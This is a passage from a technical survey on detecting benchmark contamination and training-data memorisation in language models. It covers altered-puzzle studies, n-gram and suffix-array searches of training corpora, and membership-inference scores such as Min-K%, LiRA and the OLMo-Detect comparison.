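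A completion test failed to detect memorisation of translated test questions. Yao and colleagues gave Llama the MMLU questions in English and measured how much of the answer options it reproduced. The score was 10% before any training on the MMLU test, 73% after training on the English version, and below 5% after training on any of the translations. By this measure, the models trained on translations appeared less contaminated than the original model.

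Replacing each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions detected most cases. This should make a test easier, because many of the new options have nothing to do with the question, and the original Llama model gained 26 points on MMLU. The model trained on Spanish lost 18, probably because it had learned all the options as correct answers. This method works on a whole test and cannot flag a single question in a prompt. The training was much heavier than accidental exposure would normally be, so the experiment shows that memory can cross languages but not how often it does.

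### Fragments in a longer prompt

A fragment keeps its wording but makes up only a small part of the prompt. If a script of 1,000 tokens contains a memorised puzzle of 60 tokens, and the average loss is 0.1 on the puzzle and 3 elsewhere, the average over the whole prompt is about 2.8, close to the average for a script with no memorised text. Scoring each token separately would make the puzzle stand out.

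A test item may attach a new question to a memorised passage. *Excess Separability (2026)* lists several forms of contamination, including later discussion of the benchmark and a test item's source document without its question. If a reading test pairs a memorised encyclopaedia paragraph with a new question, a detector should flag the paragraph but not the question.

The surrounding text can also affect whether a model uses its memory. *Memory vs. Context? (2026)* studies prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Poland a different capital. Across 31 models, larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, and models also tended to favour it for more frequently mentioned subjects, though model families differed widely. Rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose could change the outcome substantially.

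### Altered variants

An altered variant keeps most of the wording of a known question but has a different correct answer. A detector that uses only wording cannot tell it from a near copy, because in both a few surprising words interrupt a familiar passage. In the lion puzzle, replacing "rooms" with "cells" leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing "years" with "days" changes it because the lions would still be alive. As with the surgeon riddle, a plain flag would not show this difference.

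For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, altering numbers or conditions so that the answer changed. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, the six commercial models scored between 30% (GPT-4o) and 60% (o3), and the five open models between 22% and 50%. In one variant, the lions had gone unfed for only three days, but a model still chose their room on the grounds that they would be dead or very weak.

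In another original problem, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two collide is 3/4. In the variant they all go clockwise and cannot collide, yet GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4. One reply explicitly replaced the condition in the prompt with a random choice of direction. However, the variant says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", a clumsy phrase that invites this reading. The human evaluators also accepted only one answer per variant, even where another was plausible, so the scores may be somewhat too low. A general warning to reread the question and not use memorised solutions raised the open models' scores by only 5 to 10 points.

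*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 30 riddles from the internet and on look-alikes, made by changing a few words in each riddle so that a literal answer was enough. Each model answered every riddle and every look-alike ten times, without extended reasoning. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the look-alikes right. A hundred people got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right, so the look-alikes were not especially hard.

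To measure recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and told it to continue the text exactly. The second column of the table gives the share of riddles that each model completed almost word for word.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
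| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered versions, so a model can recall a riddle and still detect that it has been changed. The other recent models often failed. Extended reasoning might have helped them. In the earlier study, the reasoning model o3 solved twice as many altered versions as GPT-4o, though the two models also differ in other ways. Neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026.

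In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically alter mathematics questions by swapping the answer with one of the given numbers. For example, "Three boxes hold 12 eggs each; how many eggs are there?" would become "Some boxes hold 12 eggs each and 36 in total; how many boxes are there?" They measured how often 20 open-weight models gave the original answer to the altered questions. The rate was 2.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems from 2021, and 0.4% on problems from the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest.

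The lower rate on newer problems is consistent with memorisation, because models are less likely to have trained on them. But the inverted question states the original answer as one of its facts, so the model could also copy it from the prompt. When a cruder version of the method left the original question in the prompt too, the rate on grade-school problems rose from 1.4% to 5.7%. In one reply, a model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet could not be negative, and then used a false calculation to reach the original answer of 20. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive.

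### Recalling a text or overusing a style

A model could fail on a look-alike without recalling any particular riddle. Most riddles in its training data have trick answers, so it may have learned to give a trick answer to anything written like a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues found such reasoning in 90.8% of the errors on look-alikes. If this habit alone causes the errors, it would be wrong to flag the prompt as memorised content, even if a warning about the answer would be useful.

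The two explanations lead to different predictions. If recall matters, a model should do worse on look-alikes of riddles it remembers well. Fascendini and colleagues found this pattern after allowing for differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the odds of solving the genuine riddle by 43% and lowered the odds of solving its look-alike by 24%. A model that would otherwise solve a look-alike half the time would then solve it about 43% of the time.

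Recall of the exact wording seems to contribute to the failures without explaining most of them. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost word for word but failed on about half of the look-alikes. However, it closely paraphrased many riddles, so it may have remembered their content. The automatic judge recorded whether a wrong answer relied on a trick, but not whether the trick came from the original riddle. Recording that would have given more direct evidence of recall.

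Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, could separate the explanations more cleanly because they controlled the training. In their puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. A program generates the puzzles, changes part of a statement so that the solution differs while the difficulty stays about the same, and computes the new answer. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and calculated a memorisation score,

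$$\mathrm{LiMem}=\mathrm{Acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{CR}),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of puzzles the model solves and $\mathrm{CR}$ is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90% of the puzzles but only a third of those after the change, the score is 0.6.

The score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters. The models generally solved more training puzzles than new ones, but after the change they failed on a larger share of the training puzzles they had solved. All the puzzles have the same style, so a habit of style cannot explain this difference. The models also coped better with rewording than with changes to the logic, as one would expect if they had remembered solutions rather than exact sentences.

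A high score does not always mean that a model has memorised a particular puzzle. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, the models solved almost none of the puzzles, and Llama's score was about 0.8. The models could have failed simply because knights are commonly associated with honesty. The models also got better at new puzzles while memorising the old ones. Classifiers used to predict which solved puzzles a model would still solve after a change reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.79 from the text of the puzzles and replies, and 0.70 from Llama's activations.

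Both explanations have support, and the cause of most individual failures is unknown. *Load-Bearing Context (2026)* reports answers from three frontier models that contradict the altered data in puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. It does not separate recall of the published answers from expectations based on widely used languages. For riddles, researchers could separate recall from habit by writing new ones in the same style and then removing their tricks. Failures on these riddles could come only from habit.

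### Requirements for a detector

- It should mark the memorised span and leave the user's own words, new questions and the filled-in details of a template unmarked.
- It should tolerate changed words, paraphrase and translation, and state whether the model recalls the wording or only the content.
- It should show which details differ from the remembered version. For the altered lion puzzle, it would report that the first room used to be on fire and that "three days" used to be "three years", and warn that the remembered answer may no longer hold.
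- It should require evidence that the model recalls a particular text, so that a new riddle does not trigger a flag merely because it is written like a riddle.

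## Searching the training data for the prompt

The most direct way to check whether a prompt was in a model's training data is to search the data for it. This requires access to the data but not to the model. A search can establish that a text was present, and how often, but not that the model memorised it.

### From n-grams to spans

A basic search has five steps:

1. Normalise the prompt and the training data in the same way, for example by removing capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, so that trivial differences do not hide a match.
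2. Cut the prompt into n-grams, here overlapping runs of $n$ words. A prompt of 12 words contains ten runs of three words and five runs of eight.
3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the training data.
4. Merge overlapping hits into spans, so that a copied sentence appears as one passage.
5. Set a threshold, such as a minimum share of n-grams with a hit or a minimum length for a span.

The result depends heavily on $n$. Suppose the training data consists of one sentence from the lion puzzle: "The third room holds lions that have not eaten for three years." The table shows how many n-grams from each of three prompts occur in that sentence.

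| Prompt | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third **cell** holds lions that have not eaten for three years | 7 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| The third room holds lions that have not eaten for three **days** | 9 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| My two cats have not eaten for three days | 3 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Too short |

With $n=3$, an unrelated sentence about cats shares almost half of its n-grams with the puzzle. With $n=10$, changing one word near the start of a copy makes it undetectable. The prompt with "days" scores higher than the one with "cell" at every $n$, although only "days" changes the puzzle's answer. It scores higher only because "days" is the last word of its sentence, and fewer n-grams contain the last word than a word further in.

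A search for 5-token runs would flag parts of almost any prompt, because short matches with real training data are almost unavoidable. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) compared held-out documents with 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones. At least half of the tokens in the held-out documents still followed a run of six or more tokens that occurred in the training data.

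### Indexes for trillions of tokens

Reading the whole training set for every query would take too long, so search engines sort it in advance. The infini-gram engine uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Entries that begin with the same string are always next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are here. To count a string, the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Doubling the data adds only one step to each search, and a trillion tokens need about 40 steps.

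This index can count runs of any length without a preset $n$. It takes 7 bytes per token, of which 2 store the token and 5 store a position. For a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, it filled 10 terabytes and took about two days to build on one large machine. Counting a string's occurrences took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A compressed index saves space but is slower to search. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, with an index only 44% as large as the text it covers. Short queries took up to 0.4 seconds, and queries of 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds.

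*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used suffix arrays to trace the responses of the open OLMo models to their full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. For each position in a response, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs in the data. This takes one search per position, for the entire rest of the response. If that text does not occur in the data, the longest match is at the start of one of the two entries on either side of where the text would be in the sorted suffix array.

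OLMoTrace then discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps the rarest, at most one for every 20 tokens of the response. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of a run's tokens, so long runs of unusual words rank first. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining run, then merges overlapping runs and sorts the documents by relevance.

Searching for matches to an average response of 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disks. The same search would work on a prompt, though prompts can be much longer. Liu and colleagues calculate that each token requires 960 disk reads and that their disks can perform 80,000 a second. At that rate, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take two minutes.

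### Rules for finding test questions

Developers have mainly used n-gram searches to remove test questions from training data or to estimate how many it contains. They have used different match lengths, such as 50 characters for GPT-4 (2023) and 8 tokens for Llama 3 (2024). Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that developers also differed on whether to allow gaps or small differences in a match, and on how many matches a question needed to be counted. These differences make overlap figures from different developers hard to compare. The researchers proposed a shared procedure, but few developers showed interest.

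Xu and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculated

$$\eta=\frac{\text{pieces that occur in the data}}{\text{all pieces}}.$$

They called a question clean if $\eta$ was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between, using thresholds from the developers of Llama 2. When they searched DCLM-baseline, a public training set of filtered web pages, they found that 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions were dirty, but no WinoGrande questions were.

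A language model then sorted the dirty questions from all the benchmarks by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false matches, such as the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue.

Newer research tools look for the longest matching span instead of spans of a fixed length $n$. Some, such as SoftMatcha 2 (2026), also find inexact matches, in which words have been replaced, inserted or deleted.

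### What models reproduce without being asked

Researchers can also use a training-data index to measure how often models repeat training text in ordinary use. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked 200,000 model outputs against complete training sets. They wrote SimpleTrace, a faster version of OLMoTrace that merges overlapping runs only if the combined text also occurs in the data. Without that condition, a search can join pieces of two documents into a passage that neither contains.

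The tests used three models without chat training. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma trained further, with two-thirds of that further training on the Danish collection Dynaword. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text.

Each model wrote up to 256 tokens in four settings that did not try to elicit training text:

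- no prompt, only the marker that starts a document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by volunteers for a language-learning collection
- a sentence from a source that resembles the training data but is not part of it.

Barmina and colleagues removed any sentence that appeared in full in the model's training data. For comparison, they ran a prefix attack, in which the model continues the first 50 tokens of a training document. The table shows the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, excluding repetitive loops.

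| Model and data searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar source | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Full-sentence prompts rarely led to long copies. In three of the four rows, the models copied at least as much with no prompt as under the prefix attack. In the fourth, DFM Decoder's output seldom matched an English collection because the model mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt. Prompting with one common word led to fewer long copies than the prefix attack in every row, but on a broader measure that also counts shorter and slightly changed copies, the difference was not statistically significant in three of the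 four.

To compare an ordinary setting with the attack, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score,

$$\mathrm{PM}=\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c},$$

where $f_p$ is the amount of copying in the ordinary setting and $f_c$ the amount under the prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means that both produce equal amounts. For long copies, OLMo 3 scores 0.82 with no prompt and 0.08 with everyday sentences. The score is purely relative, so a model that hardly ever copies can still score high.

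Most of the text copied without a prompt was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching outputs per model and setting, focusing on the longest. About half of Comma's were licences and code, and 72 of OLMo 3's were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. But repetition does not explain all of the copying. When they counted only passages whose first 50 tokens occur once in the data, Comma still copied in 6.6% of outputs with no prompt and 5.1% under the prefix attack.

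These results cover only models without chat training, and chat training may change how much a model copies. The results concern outputs, but the method also required searching the training data for the prompts, and that search shows that a hit can mean little.

### A hit does not show memory

Of the 2,000 everyday English sentences, 826 occurred word for word in Dolma 3 and 358 in the Common Pile. Volunteers had written them as examples of the language, and most were only about a dozen tokens long. A detector that flagged every exact match would have flagged 41% of these sentences for OLMo 3.

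A longer match is better evidence that the prompt and a training document share a source, but it is still not evidence that the model memorised the text. The prefix attack used the 50-token openings of documents in the training data, so a search would find all of them. Yet the models reproduced the next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of attempts. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it completed 0.74% of them exactly. A more sensitive test of its token probabilities gave evidence of memorisation for about 2.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both tests can miss memorised text, but they suggest that the model has not memorised most passages a search finds.

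The number of copies is a better sign of memorisation than a single hit, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. An index provides this number with almost no extra computation, and a detector could use it to rank hits. But exact counts leave out near copies, and predictable text can also have a high count. Zhang and colleagues' list of overlaps between test sets and the Pile includes the alphabet and a stock phrase from law-school admission tests, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list".

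Finding a prompt's text in the training data does not show that the model used that text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of a response.

### A miss does not show absence

Exact search misses text that has been slightly changed, and longer texts are more likely to contain a change. In *Infini-gram mini*, even a difference in capitalisation prevents a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated programs.

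Such misses are central to a dispute about what memory tests prove. Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of memorised sequences and retrained the model, but it still completed many of them. They concluded that a successful completion does not prove that a text was in the training data, as defined by an n-gram rule. Cooper and colleagues reply that near copies remained, so the model had in effect still seen the text. The experiment supports both points. For a detector, finding no exact match is therefore weak evidence that the model has not seen the content.

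Finding no verbatim match is hardly evidence that the training data lacks a paraphrase, summary or translation of the prompt, and allowing for a few changed words does not help. Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, can find these, but it also returns texts that are merely about the same subject, so someone still has to judge whether each match contains the same content.

### Who can run the search

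Most developers keep their training data private even when they publish a model's parameters, so outsiders can rarely run this search. For this reason, Barmina and colleagues could not use most open-weight models.

Outsiders can search public web crawls instead, but the results depend on which crawl they choose. Xu and colleagues classed 40.1% of a sample from SQuAD, a reading test, as dirty in DCLM-baseline, compared with 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another. A match in a public crawl shows that a developer could have collected the text, but it doesn't show that a particular model trained on it.

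Cooper and colleagues could not search Llama 3.1's training data, which is not public. They needed passages that the model could not have seen, so for each book they tested, they chose another by the same author that was published after the model's training. One of these later books, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very probably seen. They had to find such quotations through web searches and remove them. With an index of the training data, the developer could have looked up each passage directly.

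## Reading memory from the model's token probabilities

Someone who cannot search the training data can still measure how well the model predicts a text. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so a text from the training data should have a lower loss than an equally difficult text that was not included. Researchers use this difference for membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour or internals whether a given text was in its training data. The best-known methods need only the probability the model gave to each token, and they combine these into one score for the whole text.

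### Six scores, from average loss to Gap-K%

The simplest score is the average loss per token, written $L(x)$ for a text $x$. A detector using this score flags every text with $L(x)$ below a threshold. The table shows the calculation for a ten-word sentence, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| | The | lions | have | not | eaten | anything | for | three | whole | years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
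| Probability | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 1.61 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The losses add up to 12.40, so the average is 1.24.

A low average may only mean that the text is easy to predict. One remedy is to divide the loss by the length of the text after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program:

$$\frac{L(x)}{\mathrm{zlib}(x)}.$$

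Zlib shortens repetitive text most. If two texts have a loss of 1.2, but one shrinks to 50 bytes and the other to 100, dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.024 and 0.012, and the less repetitive text looks more like training data. But zlib only finds repeated strings, so it cannot detect that a number sequence goes up in sevens or that a phrase is a cliché.

A second language model gives a better estimate of difficulty. The reference score is the difference between the two models' losses,

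$$L_{M}(x)-L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

If both models predict the number sequence well, the difference is close to zero. This method approximates comparing models trained with and without the text, but takes less computation. It works only if the reference model learned from similar data that did not include the text. Such a model is hard to find, because developers collect much the same web pages. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several reference models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. Most gave poor results, and combining them all did not help.

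Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, does without a second model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|I_K|}\sum_{t\in I_K}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $I_K$ is the set of those tokens. The idea is that a new text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, whereas training on the text would have made them more probable. With K = 20, the two least likely tokens in the example are "lions" and "whole", so the score is (−3.00 − 2.30)/2 = −2.65. Now take another text of ten tokens, eight with a loss of 0.3 and two with a loss of 5.0. Its average loss is also 1.24, but its Min-20% score is −5.00. Scores closer to zero suggest membership, so Min-K% separates two texts that average loss cannot.

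According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag new texts made up of common words, because they contain no very unlikely tokens. Min-K%++ addresses this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position:

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the $z_t$ values. Suppose a token with a probability of 0.01 appears at two positions. At the first, the model gave 0.9 to one other token, and $z_t$ is −3. At the second, it gave 0.02 to each of 25 tokens and 0.01 to each of 50, and $z_t$ is −1, because almost any token there would have been unlikely. Min-K% would treat both positions alike. The calculation needs the probabilities of the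 whole vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, compare each token with the model's top prediction instead of the mean:

$$g_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\max_v \log p(v\mid x_{<t})}{\sigma_t}.$$

Kwak and Kim argue that confident errors should be rarer on members, because each training step pushes down every wrong token in proportion to its probability, and so pushes hardest against a wrong token that the model strongly favoured. They construct two sets of predictions in which the observed token has the same Min-K%++ value, although the model is confidently wrong in one and only uncertain in the other, and show that Gap-K% distinguishes them. Gap-K% also averages $g_t$ over a sliding window before selecting the lowest K%, because models tend to memorise whole phrases.

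### Test sets that gave the answer away

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* also introduced WikiMIA, a test set with Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 or later as non-members. The paper reported that Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% in AUROC. On the longest excerpts that Kwak and Kim used, AUROC rises with almost every refinement, from 0.67 for average loss to 0.77 for Gap-K%. But pages about 2023 also differ from pages about 2016 in ways unrelated to whether a model was trained on them.

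In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and not the model. Their first classifier for WikiMIA labelled a text a member if every date in it fell before 2023. It caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published result, from Min-K%++, was 43.2%. A classifier that used only which words a text contained, and not their order, caught 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined, five of which appear in the table.

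| Test set | Measure | Best method using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older and newer books) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
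| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the rules were very crude. To distinguish all earlier arXiv papers from those of one month, Das and colleagues called a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which produced no false positives. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a term linked to a conference with a March deadline.

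Because a blind classifier succeeds on these test sets, they cannot be used to tell whether the other methods got any information from the model. Das and colleagues expected the same flaw in the book collection used for DE-COP, the multiple-choice test in which ChatGPT picked out real passages from among paraphrases.

### Scores on matched texts

A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source, split at random. The Pile comes with a test set that its creators held back from training, and Duan and colleagues used it to evaluate Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. For the largest model, AUROC on the whole Pile was 0.51 for average loss, 0.52 for the zlib score, 0.52 for Min-K% and 0.56 for the reference score. They also tested seven sources separately, and only GitHub code gave values above 0.6.

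They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. The reference score's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model and the members were the same.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on matched texts. Pre-training uses most texts about once, among billions of others, so each has little effect on the model. Non-members also share much of their wording with the training data. In held-out Wikipedia articles, more than 30% of seven-word runs also appeared in the training data. When the researchers kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUROC of average loss rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on Wikipedia and from 0.51 to 0.78 on medical papers. They warn against treating the filtered comparison as a better test, because it selects the non-members that least resemble the training data.

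Duan and colleagues released their texts and code as MIMIR, which became a standard benchmark. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* says that MIMIR's training and test texts have no large differences because the original split was random. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *CheckMIABench* because the two sets went through different filters. When two near-identical documents were both in the training set, deduplication left one of them, but when both were in the test set, the later comparison with the training data could leave both. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a blind word-based classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some versions of MIMIR.

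Wang and colleagues instead used snapshots of Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of training. They treated texts used before that step as members and texts used afterwards as non-members. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data before training began, so the two groups differ only by chance. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected for a random split. Six published methods, tested on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scored in the same range, and none was significantly better than guessing.

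### The strongest test: retraining the model

Cheap scores might fail only because they estimate a text's difficulty badly. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied a much more expensive method called LiRA, for likelihood ratio attack. It trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them learn from any given text. If $\ell$ is the loss of the model under test on text $x$, the score is

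$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(\ell\mid \text{models trained with }x)}{p(\ell\mid \text{models trained without }x)}.$$

Suppose models trained on a text have losses of around 2.0 on it, and models trained without it have losses of around 2.1. If losses within each group typically vary by 0.3, a loss of 2.0 is only weak evidence that a model was trained on the text.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each test. When the models saw each text once, with an amount of data suited to their size, AUROC ranged from 0.55, for the largest model, to 0.70. For a model with 140 million parameters, repeating the data raised AUROC from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the results did not change steadily with size, so the exact values are a poor guide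 to current models. But the results suggest that crude scores are not the only reason the signal is weak.

LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many members, its chance of identifying them was close to one half and varied with the order of the training data, so another training run could reverse the verdict. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, only 713 were members, in a pool where half of all texts were. If only one text in a hundred were a member, the same strength of evidence would mean that about 2% of flagged texts were members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA's precision drops when members are rare and models generalise well, and recommends using it to rank texts rather than to pick out a small set of members.

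Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from detecting that the model memorised it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 members and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable member, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining the text at least once. Training had changed the model's loss on these texts, but the model had not memorised them in the sense of being able to recall them.

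### OLMo-Detect and the current state

The most thorough recent comparison is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 methods on the open model OLMo 2. The researchers drew texts from nine kinds of data used at three stages: pre-training, a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected high-quality data, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and length, and on date and quality where possible. They also searched the training data and rejected non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token runs occurred in it. A blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of data.

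The best simple method was the zlib score, with an average AUROC of 0.68. The best of three methods that learn from labelled examples only equalled it. The table shows these results alongside those that Kwak and Kim report for two older test sets. The results in the three columns come from different models, so they are best compared within each column.

| Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR, Wikipedia only | OLMo-Detect |
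|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Loss relative to compressed length | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gap-K% | 0.77 | 0.59 | Not tested |

Min-K%++ was one of the best scores on the date-split test set but the worst of those tested on OLMo-Detect. Shi and colleagues suggest that its comparison with alternative tokens removes part of the membership signal as well as the effect of how hard the text is to predict.

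The average of 0.68 combines very different results for different kinds of data. The more effective methods had an average AUROC of 0.50 on scientific papers and 0.62 on web pages, but 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. With the largest model (32 billion parameters), the zlib score reached 0.99 on GSM8K. These texts average only about 210 tokens, so a single short passage can sometimes give a clear signal.

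The number of copies does not explain this pattern. The web pages occurred nine times each in the training data, while another easily detected set of mathematics problems occurred 1.5 times on average. That count excludes reworded versions of the same problems, which could have contributed. Ordinary mathematical web pages were not especially detectable, which rules out mathematics in general as the cause.

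Even 0.68 may be slightly too high. The filter applied to non-members resembles the one that raised scores in the experiments by Duan and colleagues. It may have removed texts with familiar phrases, and a blind classifier that counts single words would not detect their removal.

Shi and colleagues also tested the methods with the two groups mismatched. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUROC of average loss by 0.29 but lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. A flawed test set can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it is. The same problem affects detectors for prompts, because a threshold chosen on encyclopaedia articles may be wrong for recipes or computer code.

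One of the tested methods, ReCaLL, puts a non-member text in front of the candidate and measures how the loss changes. The method relies on the extra text disrupting the model's predictions more for members. On GSM8K, the added problem instead served as a worked example and improved the predictions for members, so AUROC fell to 0.10. The probabilities of a passage in a prompt therefore depend on what the user wrote before it.

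### Gradients and further training

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can use gradients as well as probabilities. A gradient gives the direction and size of the parameter changes that would lower the loss on a text. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches small matrices to the model and calculates the gradient for these without changing any parameters. Familiar texts should require smaller changes, concentrated in fewer places. A small classifier, trained on texts labelled as members or non-members of the training data, uses eight measurements of the gradients' size, position and concentration.

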